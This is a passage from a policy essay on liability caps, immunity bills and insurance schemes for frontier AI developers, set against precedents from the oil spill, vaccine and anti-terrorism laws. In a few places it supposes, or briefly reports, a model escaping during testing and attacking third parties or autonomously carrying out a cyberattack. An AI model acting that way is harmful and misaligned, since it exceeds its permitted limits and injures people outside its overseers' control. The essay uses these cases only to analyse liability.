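MGM also argued that victims could sue only the seller of the approved service, and MGM was the buyer. DHS had interpreted the act this way in 2006, reasoning that a customer sued over a failed product would sue the seller in turn. But the statute gives reason to doubt this interpretation, because it requires the seller's insurance to protect its customers and suppliers too, and they would have little need for that insurance if nobody could sue them.

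Even if DHS was right, the victims mainly blamed the hotel for not noticing that a guest was filling his suite with guns, which had little to do with concert security. Smart (2019) argues in *The Route 91 Harvest Festival Shooting* that MGM was therefore stretching the act beyond its purpose. A lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* also thought MGM's reading was much too broad, and called the case the act's first test in 15 years.

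If MGM had won, the victims could have claimed only from the security company, up to the insurance DHS had required. The security company's certification might have reduced that amount to zero. Instead, MGM agreed in October 2019 to a settlement that eventually paid $800 million. MGM paid $49 million of this and its insurers paid $751 million, according to Ritter's *Judge approves $800 million Las Vegas shooting settlement* (2020). MGM did not admit liability. The parties settled before they had to exchange evidence, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, an account by MGM's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson. The courts never ruled on MGM's interpretation, so it is still unclear how far the act protects an approved company's customers.

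### The oil spill cap and its exceptions

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, makes offshore oil companies strictly liable for cleanup costs and for damages such as lost earnings and harm to wildlife. Liability for cleanup is unlimited, but the Act automatically caps liability for damages from an offshore well, originally at $75 million. Companies must also show that they could pay for a spill, but the required amount never exceeds $150 million, which is now less than the cap.

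The company loses the cap if it or its contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or cooperate with the cleanup. Regulators inspect wells and approve drilling plans, but they do not certify in advance that a company qualifies for the cap. If the company and its victims disagree about whether the cap applies, a court decides after the spill.

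The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, financed mainly by a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil, pays for urgent cleanup work. It also pays valid claims that the responsible company has not settled within 90 days, then tries to recover the money from the company. If the company's liability cap applies, the fund covers damages above it. In 2010 the fund could spend at most $1 billion on one spill, including up to $500 million for natural resources. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report on liability for AI agents, describes the fund as primarily a backup to traditional liability.

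Suppose a spill costs $300 million to clean up and causes $1 billion of lost income along the coast, and the cap is $167.8 million. The company pays $467.8 million and the fund pays the other $832.2 million. If a court finds that the company was grossly negligent, the company owes the entire $1.3 billion.

### What BP paid after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. In June, under pressure from President Obama, BP promised to put $20 billion into a trust for claims and other costs. Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the September 11 fund, took charge of paying individuals and businesses. BP formally waived the $75 million liability cap in October while denying that it had been grossly negligent.

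The waiver may have cost BP little. A federal judge found in September 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, so the cap would probably not have applied anyway. But without the waiver, a fisherman who lost a year's income might have waited more than four years to learn whether BP owed him full compensation.

BP spent more than $14 billion on the response and cleanup. In 2016 it settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, which included a $5.5 billion penalty and $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources. The payment for natural resources alone was 108 times the cap. BP also paid well over $10 billion to individuals and businesses, and $4 billion to settle criminal charges. By 2018 it put the total cost at about $65 billion before tax. It could deduct much of this from its taxable income, so taxpayers bore part of the cost.

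The loss of the cap helped victims because BP could sell tens of billions of dollars of assets. If a company worth $3 billion had owned the well, victims would soon have depended on a fund that could spend only $1 billion.

Gross negligence by Transocean, the BP contractor that owned the rig, could have removed BP's statutory liability cap but not Transocean's contractual indemnity from BP. BP had promised to cover pollution claims against Transocean if the oil came from the well. In 2012 the court enforced that promise even for Transocean's gross negligence, though not for punitive damages or civil penalties.

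The House of Representatives voted in 2010 to abolish the cap for offshore wells, but the Senate did not. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) could adjust the cap only for inflation. BOEM (2014) raised it to $133.65 million, the first increase in 24 years, and BOEM (2023) raised it to about $167.8 million. In a separate announcement, BOEM (2023) described this as the most it could do without new legislation. Adjusted for inflation, the cap was still roughly what it had been in 1990, despite a spill that cost $65 billion.

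### The vaccine injury fund

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 replaced most lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers with claims on a fund. In the early 1980s, parents began suing over a whooping cough vaccine that they believed had caused brain damage. Two of its three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

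A vaccine enters the scheme once the government has licensed it, recommended it for routine use in children or pregnant women, and begun to tax it. The tax is 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed at $2.25. Manufacturers pay the tax and pass it on in the price.

An injured person files a claim against the government, and an official called a special master decides it. The claimant does not have to prove fault. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the special master presumes the vaccine caused it. Otherwise, the claimant must prove causation. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, or $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the claimant's lawyers too, even if the claim fails.

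Haykel puts the compensation paid since the 1980s at over $4 billion. More than 11,000 people have received awards, slightly under half of those whose claims the program had decided by 2025. In recent years, there has been about one award for every million doses distributed. If the average award is roughly $400,000, the fund needs only about 40 cents per dose for awards but collects at least 75 cents, which helps explain its unspent balance of more than $4 billion.

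Claimants complain that the process is slow and adversarial. GAO found in 2014 that most claims took several years, partly because government lawyers contest causation when the injury is not on the list. Congress has not changed the $250,000 limits since 1986, and they would be about three times as high if indexed to inflation. People who miss the three-year deadline usually get nothing. People injured by Covid vaccines have had to use a different federal program, which by 2025 had compensated only a few dozen of more than 10,000 claimants.

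Another criticism is that the fund pays for some injuries that vaccines did not cause. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not accept that the vaccine was responsible. This is partly a result of making compensation easier to obtain, since requiring stricter proof would also exclude some people whom vaccines did injure.

A claimant who rejects the program's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but has few ways to win. Hannah Bruesewitz developed seizures as a baby in 1992 after receiving a whooping cough vaccine. The government removed her seizure disorder from the official list a month before her parents filed a claim, and the special master denied it. Her parents then sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act bars all claims over a vaccine's design. Manufacturers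 remain liable for badly made batches and inadequate warnings, although courts presume a warning is adequate if it meets federal requirements. They can owe punitive damages if they deceived the regulator.

A manufacturer pays the same tax per dose however many people its vaccine injures, so the tax gives it no reason to make the vaccine safer. The Court's majority largely left improvements in design to regulators and the market. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Food and Drug Administration decides whether a vaccine is safe enough to sell but does not make manufacturers adopt a better design when one becomes available.

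### Checking the condition before or after an accident

In the earlier example, a firm can spend $20 million to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. With an unconditional $1 billion cap, the precautions save it only $5 million in expected damages, so it doesn't take them. If the cap applies only to firms that take the precautions, a firm rich enough to pay the full damages expects to pay $100 million if it skips them and $25 million, including their cost, if it takes them. Even the firm with $3 billion in assets would take them, because skipping them would cost it an expected $30 million. A conditional cap can make both firms more careful than an unconditional cap does, and it makes the poorer firm more careful than unlimited liability does.

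This works whether a regulator checks the precautions beforehand or a court checks them afterwards, as long as neither makes mistakes. If courts caught only half of the careless firms, the poorer firm would expect to pay $20 million for skipping the precautions, which is less than the $25 million cost of taking them and keeping the cap. Rich firms would still take the precautions, because they have much more to lose if caught.

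When a court tests a safety condition after an accident, it knows what went wrong. It can also consider precautions that no regulator thought to require, and conduct that changed after an inspection. But nobody knows whether the cap applies until the case ends. An insurer cannot know whether the firm's liability will be $1 billion or $10 billion, which removes much of the economic reason for having a cap. The oil law's exception for breaches of safety rules makes this worse, because offshore drilling is subject to so many rules that investigators of a major spill have a good chance of finding a breach that contributed to it.

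With prior approval, the company and its insurer know in advance how much they could lose, although the SAFETY Act makes this less certain by requiring a declaration of terrorism. But an approved company has little financial reason to do more than the regulator asked. Suppose another $10 million of precautions would halve the remaining 0.5% risk. They would be worth $25 million to society but only $2.5 million to a firm with a secure $1 billion cap.

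Regulators also miss errors in the plans they review. In 2009 the federal agency responsible for offshore drilling approved a BP spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses, which live in the Arctic, among the local wildlife. If approval of that plan had secured BP's liability cap, the victims of Deepwater Horizon would have borne losses because of the agency's carelessness as well as BP's. For AI, even a careful review might soon be out of date. Haykel warns that new capabilities could make safeguards obsolete within weeks or a few months.

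The SAFETY Act relies almost entirely on prior approval, and the oil law on a court's judgment after the spill. The vaccine act uses both, since a regulator approves a vaccine's design in advance and people can later sue over how the manufacturer made a particular batch. This division makes sense when a regulator can test a design thoroughly before sale but cannot watch every day of production.

| | SAFETY Act | Oil Pollution Act | Vaccine act |
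|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Approved technology and required insurance | No gross negligence, willful misconduct or rule breach that caused the spill | Licensed, recommended and taxed vaccine |
| Who checks | DHS, before an attack | A court, after a spill | Regulators before sale; courts for bad batches and warnings |
| Protection | Cap at required insurance; certification can block claims entirely | Cap on damages ($167.8 million for offshore wells in 2023), but not on cleanup | Claims go to the fund first; no lawsuits over design |
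| What forfeits it | For certification, fraud or willful misconduct in the application | Failing the condition, not reporting the spill, or not helping with the cleanup | Deceiving the regulator allows punitive damages |
| Who compensates victims | The seller or its insurer, up to the cap | The company, then a fund financed by an oil tax | A fund financed by a vaccine tax |

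## AI bills that offer developers protection for compliance

Several American bills and laws would give legal protection to AI developers that meet safety conditions. The main ones block victims' claims, make the claims harder to prove, or let a court treat compliance as evidence that the developer was careful. None of them caps damages at a dollar amount, so a developer that loses in court still owes victims the full damages.

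An example shows how these proposals differ. Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to plan the release of a toxic chemical, which contaminates part of a city and causes $2 billion of property damage. The attacker has no money, but the developer could pay the full amount. The developer met every condition for legal protection but ignored warnings that users could get around its chemistry safeguards. A court might find ordinary negligence, gross negligence (roughly, an extreme lack of care) or recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk). Under some of these proposals, the victims' compensation depends entirely on which of these the court finds.

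### Ball's private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be immune from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. These organisations could withdraw the protection from developers that broke their rules.

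This immunity would not cover a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped during testing and attacked third parties, the developer could still be liable, so Ball's scheme would not protect OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face over the July 2026 break-in. The immunity also would not affect claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes.

Ball compares AI to telephone and electricity networks. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI has an even wider range of uses and misuses. That range creates a problem for negligence law, which normally makes a company liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. If a model can help with almost any intellectual task, its developer could foresee almost any kind of misuse. Ball also worries that victims would sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one, and that a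 single bad ruling could set back American developers in their competition with China.

The comparison with phone companies is weak for catastrophic misuse. Nobody expects a phone company to listen to calls for signs of fraud, but AI developers monitor how people use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Ball himself lists usage monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks among the tasks that only a developer can take primary responsibility for. Developers also test for particular dangers, including help with chemical weapons, so a court would not have to decide whether they could have foreseen every possible misuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the companies with this kind of protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

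Ball's complaint about the cost of lawsuits is stronger. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. At that rate, the victims of the chemical attack might keep $1 billion of a $2 billion payment. But Ball's framework has no fund like the vaccine program's, and the victims would receive nothing from the developer if it had been merely negligent.

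Ball also offers softer versions. In one, the immunity would apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the threshold, either courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, or the developer would have no protection. The second option would do roughly the opposite of a cap. A developer that negligently contributed to $400 million of damage would owe nothing, and one that negligently contributed to $2 billion of damage would owe all of it. Under a $1 billion cap, the first would owe $400 million and the second $1 billion.

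This version would preserve the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, but it would lead to expensive disputes over how much damage an accident had done. A negligent developer would owe nothing if it persuaded a court to value the damage at $499 million instead of $501 million. Ball notes that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before any litigation.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from claims that arise when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other licensed professional relies on a model while serving a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how the model works, how it performed in tests and where it is known to fail. It would have 30 days to update this information after releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. A developer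 that acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct would lose the protection. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire with the current Congress in January 2027.

The idea is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. A doctor has the training to question a model's advice and usually carries malpractice insurance, so a patient who can't sue the developer can still seek compensation from the doctor. The idea works badly for catastrophic mistakes. If an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation and a dam failed, the damage could reach $2 billion, while the engineer's firm might have only $10 million of insurance and few other assets. With the developer immune, the victims would recover about 0.5% of their losses.

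The act would not apply to the chemical attack, because the attacker is not a professional serving a client. The victims could bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois's SB 3444 protects developers only when the harm exceeds its threshold for a catastrophe, which the chemical attack does. The developer would then owe nothing if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published at the time of release a report summarising its safety tests.

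These conditions require very little of developers. Under the Illinois bill, a developer must state whether and how it will use third parties to assess risk, but it does not need an outside audit. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, the thresholds at which it would act, and its safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer can redact trade secrets, and it can skip both publications if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risk between the new model and one it evaluated earlier.

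A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's AI safety code or by giving a federal agency access to its models. Giving access is a more serious condition, because the agency would have to be able to test the models and publish information about the results. But the models would not have to pass the tests, and the agency would not need the power to block their release.

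Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework would count too. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so they might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

The bill's scope is strange. Apart from attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it covers only criminal conduct in which the model "acts with no meaningful human intervention". The bill would probably not protect the developer if a hacker directed a model throughout a $2 billion cyberattack, but the developer could be immune if the model escaped and carried out the same attack by itself. Ball's framework would roughly reverse these two outcomes.

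Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI testified in support of the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind. She also thought intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

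By May, OpenAI had changed its position. Caitlin Niedermeyer, representing the company, told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", as Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported. The bill never got out of committee, although the Senate extended its deadline three times, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026). It will lapse when the legislative term ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive and pass it first.

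Illinois passed SB 315 instead, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. It requires large frontier developers to have a third-party audit every year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The audit requirement begins in January 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, state officials will enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it. This restriction does not in itself prevent victims from bringing ordinary tort claims.

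### California moves from immunity to evidence

California's SB 813 at first closely resembled Ball's proposal. Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version would have let a developer defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its model. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as "civil immunity". By May, the bill instead offered a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

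In its weakest form, a presumption of reasonable care can give developers almost no extra protection. It only requires victims to produce some evidence of carelessness before the case can go to a jury, which they would usually need anyway because negligence plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness. The presumption can come close to immunity if the statute demands unusually strong evidence or limits how victims can rebut it. Texas, for instance, presumes that a drug's warnings are adequate if federal regulators approved them, and lets patients rebut this in only a few listed ways.

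A presumption of care also does not protect developers from strict liability, which applies regardless of how careful they were. It would become much less useful to them if a state adopted a strict liability bill such as the Future of Life Institute's.

Ohio's House Bill 628 would create the kind of presumption that California abandoned. If the bill became law, the victims of the chemical attack could use the ignored warnings to show that the developer had been careless despite its certificate.

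California enacted a much weaker provision in September 2026. Under the final text, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of this phrase is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations in a similar way. The jury can consider a company's compliance but can still find that a careful company would have done more.

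The provision makes the fact of an audit relevant but does not mention whether the developer passed. Under a companion law, AB 1405, an auditor's report must list any deficiencies the auditor found and how the developer could fix them. If the auditor had warned about the weak safeguards and the developer had left them in place, the victims of the chemical attack might therefore rely on the audit more than the developer does.

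Developers probably cannot use the provision yet, because California first has to decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organisations, the top tier of auditors under the law. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria. All auditors who check compliance with California's AI laws must register by 2029, but neither law requires a developer to hire one.

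Connecticut's Public Act 26-100 also treats verification as evidence, so a verified developer can still lose a negligence case. Virginia enacted a framework for verification organisations in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

### What the victims of the $2 billion attack could recover

Under any of the rules, the victims would first have to prove duty and causation, which the attacker's crime makes harder. The table shows what they would recover if they succeeded, before legal costs, depending on how badly the court thinks the developer behaved.

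| Rule | What victims must prove about the developer's conduct | If it was negligent | If it was grossly negligent | If it was reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Lack of reasonable care | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Ball's full safe harbor | Gross negligence, recklessness or deceit | 0 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| RISE Act | Lack of reasonable care, because the act does not apply | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
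| Illinois SB 3444 | Recklessness or intent | 0 | 0 | $2 billion |
| Ohio HB 628 | Lack of reasonable care, despite a presumption | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Connecticut and California | Lack of reasonable care, with verification as evidence | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

SB 3444 leaves open who must prove whether the developer was reckless. The answer could decide many cases, because the evidence of what a developer knew is mostly in its own emails and test results. A court might require the developer to show that it qualified for the immunity, which would help victims who had no access to those records.

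Even weak protection can be valuable to a developer in a case this large. Suppose that under ordinary law the victims have a 50% chance of proving negligence, so their claim is worth $1 billion on average. If the developer's audit reduces that chance to 45%, the claim is worth $900 million, and the developer could expect to settle for about $100 million less. Victims would still have a strong claim, unlike under SB 3444.

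### Paying for verification without immunity

The main argument for strong protection is that developers might not volunteer for audits without it. Ball concedes that some would probably decline to join if the reward were only a rebuttable presumption.

The same case shows why. If the chance of the attack is 1% a year, the developer's expected liability under ordinary law is $10 million a year:

1% × 50% × $2 billion = $10 million

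Full immunity would remove almost all of this cost. A presumption that cut the victims' chance of winning to 40% would save the developer $2 million a year, and California's rule would save it $1 million if an audit cut that chance to 45%. A developer that cared only about this risk would pay $3 million a year for audits in return for immunity, but not for either of the weaker protections. But an audit might also protect the developer from other lawsuits, or reassure its customers and insurers. Ball thinks certification might matter more to a developer's reputation than an ordinary government fine.

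Illinois's audit law shows that a state can require audits without offering developers immunity in return. The endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that at least two of the largest developers find such a law acceptable. It applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, however, so many smaller companies would be exempt.

Compulsory audits also have weaknesses. Ball thinks government regulators adapt too slowly to set good standards for frontier AI, and he wants several private bodies to compete to write better ones. But a legislature could require developers to choose one of those bodies without giving developers immunity from liability.

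### Whether disclosure is worth immunity

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stricter AI liability bills, called SB 3444 "pretty indefensible". He objected that it offered near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

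Publishing a protocol has some value, because outside researchers can criticise it and employees can point to it when managers want to cut corners. But SB 3444 would have rewarded vague protocols. A developer would have kept its immunity by following its own protocol, so every specific promise would have added risk. A company that promised to delay any model that failed a particular chemistry test could have lost billions of dollars by breaking that promise, while one that promised to "consider appropriate measures" would have been much safer in court.

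The bill would also have removed much of the financial incentive to spend on safety. Suppose better monitoring of users would cost $4 million a year and halve the 1% chance of the chemical attack, preventing $10 million of expected damage. Under ordinary law, if the victims still had a 50% chance of winning, the monitoring would reduce the developer's expected liability by $5 million a year, which is more than it would cost. Under SB 3444, the monitoring would save the developer nothing unless going without it was reckless.

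Ball's safe harbor could do better than ordinary law here, because a private regulator could require the monitoring, and a developer that skipped it would risk losing its entire immunity. This depends on the regulator knowing that the monitoring works and being willing to require it.

Schwarcz and Wolff found a lack of agreement about AI safety measures, so the standards may not be good enough to justify protecting developers who comply with them. Ball answers that competition between private regulators would help discover which standards work, and that lawmakers could later judge the regulators by the number of incidents among the developers they certify.

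That would be a good way to learn about common harms such as fraud, but regulators would learn very little about catastrophes, because a bad standard could go years without causing one. In the meantime, the victims of any catastrophe would bear the losses. The approach in California and Connecticut suits immature standards better, because a court can give an audit little weight if the standard behind it was poor. It also lets audits become more valuable to developers as standards improve, without a new law.

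### How developers might choose a lenient verifier

Weil's other main objection is that developers would shop around for a lenient verifier. A strict verifier could lose customers, and a developer that chose a lenient one would get the same legal protection.

Ball tries to prevent this by making certified developers share the consequences. If a private regulator ignored its clients' violations, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. Retrospective premiums give reactor owners a similar, though weak, interest in one another's safety.

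The threat to revoke a regulator's licence would be less convincing if that regulator certified most of the leading developers. Revocation would expose all of them to liability at once, including any that had done nothing wrong, and the government might hesitate to do that to a major industry. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants the government to use it only for serious misconduct. He leaves open whether developers would lose their immunity for an accident that had already happened. If they lost it only for later accidents, the victims of the accident that revealed the regulator's failings would still get nothing.

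Revocation would also make insurance harder to price. A competitor's accident could raise a developer's liability for misuse from almost nothing to unlimited, so the developer's insurer would have to study the competitor as well.

California relies more on rules about money and independence. A developer can pay the organisation that verifies it, but only at market rates, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The state can revoke an organisation's designation for conflicts of interest or poor work. Under AB 1405, auditors cannot review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. These rules prevent the most obvious abuses, but developers still choose their auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

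An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

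A state could collect a fee from every developer, assign the verifiers itself, and pay a second organisation to check a sample of the results. Neither Ball's outline nor California's law requires this. AI audits are harder to repeat than measurements of chimney smoke because they require more judgement, and few organisations can do them, but neither difficulty is a reason to let developers pick their own verifiers.

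Verifiers also need people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for, or own shares in, the companies they would inspect. Ball suggests verifiers could make staff sell such shares, keep recent industry employees off their boards, and limit how many staff come from the industry. Each restriction would make verifiers more independent but also make hiring harder.

The case for independent verification comes from a small group of connected people. Fathom, a nonprofit, developed the model behind these bills, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the California bill. Ball was a Fathom fellow when he published his framework, though he wrote that the views were his alone. Fathom also sponsored the CSIS paper on AI insurance, which defends independent verification. These ties don't make the arguments wrong, but the three sources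 should not be counted as separate endorsements.

### When a certified model changes

A certificate can also go out of date quickly. Ball reports that developers update their models almost every week, so a model could change about 50 times between the annual audits he proposes. A developer might also give an old model a new tool, such as one for ordering chemicals online, without changing the model itself.

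He would address part of the problem by having private regulators certify companies instead of individual models. A regulator would examine how a developer tests its updates and responds to incidents, and those procedures may remain useful when the model changes. He also expects regulators to use AI agents to monitor developers between audits. This is plausible for routine checks, but it would require developers to give outsiders continuous access to sensitive systems.

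SB 3444 dealt much less well with changes in a developer's conduct or its models. A developer had to follow its safety protocol before releasing a model, but apparently not afterwards. A developer that later stopped monitoring for chemical weapons research would keep its immunity unless a court found that it had been reckless. The exemption for similar models was also weak because the developer made the first judgement about whether a new model was materially different from the last. Small updates that each looked unimportant could together produce a dangerous new capability.

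SAFETY Act approvals can also go out of date, but an approved scanner at least stays the same after it is tested. A frontier model may be much more capable than the version an auditor tested.

Rules that treat an audit as evidence adapt most easily when a model changes after the audit. The victims of the chemical attack could show that the auditor had tested an earlier version, and a jury could ignore the audit if the differences mattered. The victims could use the same evidence to rebut a presumption, depending on how the statute limits rebuttal. But neither rule requires the developer to get another audit.

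California may try to keep verification more up to date. Newsom's order asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether verifiers could work on site at frontier developers and whether they should independently check developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. On-site verifiers could see changes as they happened, but they might grow too close to the people they were checking. Nuclear regulators face the same problem and move their resident inspectors between plants every few years.

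### Federal drafts and state lawsuits

Congress could replace all of these state rules. Ball has described a federal standard that would shield developers from most legal liability as the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the AI industry, according to the California Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*. He also prefers a federal version of his own framework, because developers would gain less from immunity in one state if victims could still sue them in others.

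Some federal drafts would instead leave developers exposed to state claims. The AI LEAD Act's product liability rules would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections. Developers would therefore face federal claims in addition to many state ones. Anthropic's framework for its AEGIS Act also rejects automatic immunity from state claims.

Much of the effect of the bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and of the Democratic proposals of October 2026, depends on how they would preempt, or override, state law. Congress could replace the states' rules on audits and incident reports but still let people sue under state tort law, or it could end both. A small difference in wording can decide which happens.

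Congress barred states from imposing their own safety "requirements" on medical devices, in a law that did not expressly mention lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the law still prevented a patient injured when a catheter burst from suing over its design, because a jury's verdict would also impose a state requirement. The catheter had gone through the federal government's most thorough approval process for devices. A law that barred states from imposing requirements on frontier models might also block lawsuits by the victims of the chemical attack, even if federal regulators had examined the model far less carefully.

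Congress can reduce this risk by adding a sentence that preserves state tort claims, but courts may still block some of them. The federal car safety law contained such a sentence, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a car without an airbag because the claim conflicted with regulators' decision to let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. If a federal AI law gave developers a similar choice of safeguards, they could argue that juries may not hold them liable for choosing an approved one.

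## Designing a capped and pooled scheme for AI developers

The bills that would protect AI developers from lawsuits do not set aside any money for victims. Lawmakers could instead copy the nuclear industry's liability scheme by limiting what developers owe for a catastrophe and requiring them to arrange in advance to pay everything up to that limit.

### Trout's liability regime

Trout proposed such a regime in 2024. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", which he defines as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The model's developer would face strict, exclusive and limited liability to third parties, and would have to insure against it.

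Even under strict liability, the developer could argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. For example, a company that ignored a warning and left an infected system running for a week might recover only what it would have lost by shutting the system down promptly.

Strict liability would remove one reason for an insurer to keep safety standards low. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. Trout points out in his later article that a single insurer covering every developer could therefore reduce claims by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Under strict liability, the insurer would have to pay for accidents whatever the standard was.

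Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer. Suppose insurers are willing to risk $3 billion on one AI accident. If victims can sue the developer, its cloud provider and the company that deployed the model, all three will want cover for the same accident, and each might get only $1 billion. With exclusive liability, the full $3 billion can go into the developer's policy. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the developer could generally still seek money from the other companies afterwards.

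The words "easily could have" would bring near misses into the regime. If a model escaped from a test and did $5 million of damage before its developer stopped it, the victims would not have to prove negligence. Insurers would also see more claims than if the regime covered only catastrophes. But a court would have to decide how much worse the accident could have been, which is harder than measuring the damage it did.

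### Making developers insure one another

In 2025, Trout described the insurance in more detail. Only a few frontier developers would need it, and each would need at least about $2 billion of cover, for specified catastrophes only. The policy could not exclude weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure, or systemic risks from AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a developer could not use a captive insurer that covered nobody else.

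He contrasts this with a law that requires many companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would compete for that business, but they would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest developers would insure themselves through captive insurers, which would do little to correct the developers' misjudgments.

Based on conversations with insurers, Trout believes that developers could buy a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. At those prices, an insurer would break even if it had to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects insurers to refuse to sell AI catastrophe cover much above $500 million.

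Trout's proposed law would therefore require about four times as much cover as he thinks the market would provide. He wants this shortage to force the creation of a new insurer. Developers could form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. If they did not, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price. If neither insurer appeared, the law would stop frontier development, which Trout does not want.

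A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know far more about frontier models than insurers do. But the members would also be competitors, so they might agree on lenient standards that save them all money, or impose strict ones that mainly hurt a rival. They would have to share safety information without revealing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law. Independent directors and government inspections could reduce these problems.

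### The layers in the industry report

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines a developers' mutual with catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop. Its 37 authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, but they do not all endorse every claim. Trout is the corresponding author, so the paper's support for a mutual is not independent of his own articles.

A catastrophe bond moves risk from insurers to investors. Investors might put $1 billion into a trust and receive high interest while no disaster occurs. If a disaster meets the bond's conditions, the trust pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that frontier developers could sponsor such bonds themselves. The money would be in the trust before an accident happened, so victims would not depend on a developer's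 solvency. Setting aside the money in advance also makes the bonds expensive. They provide only about 0.5% of the capacity in the cyber insurance market, according to the industry report. Investors would also know much less about a model than the developer selling them its risk.

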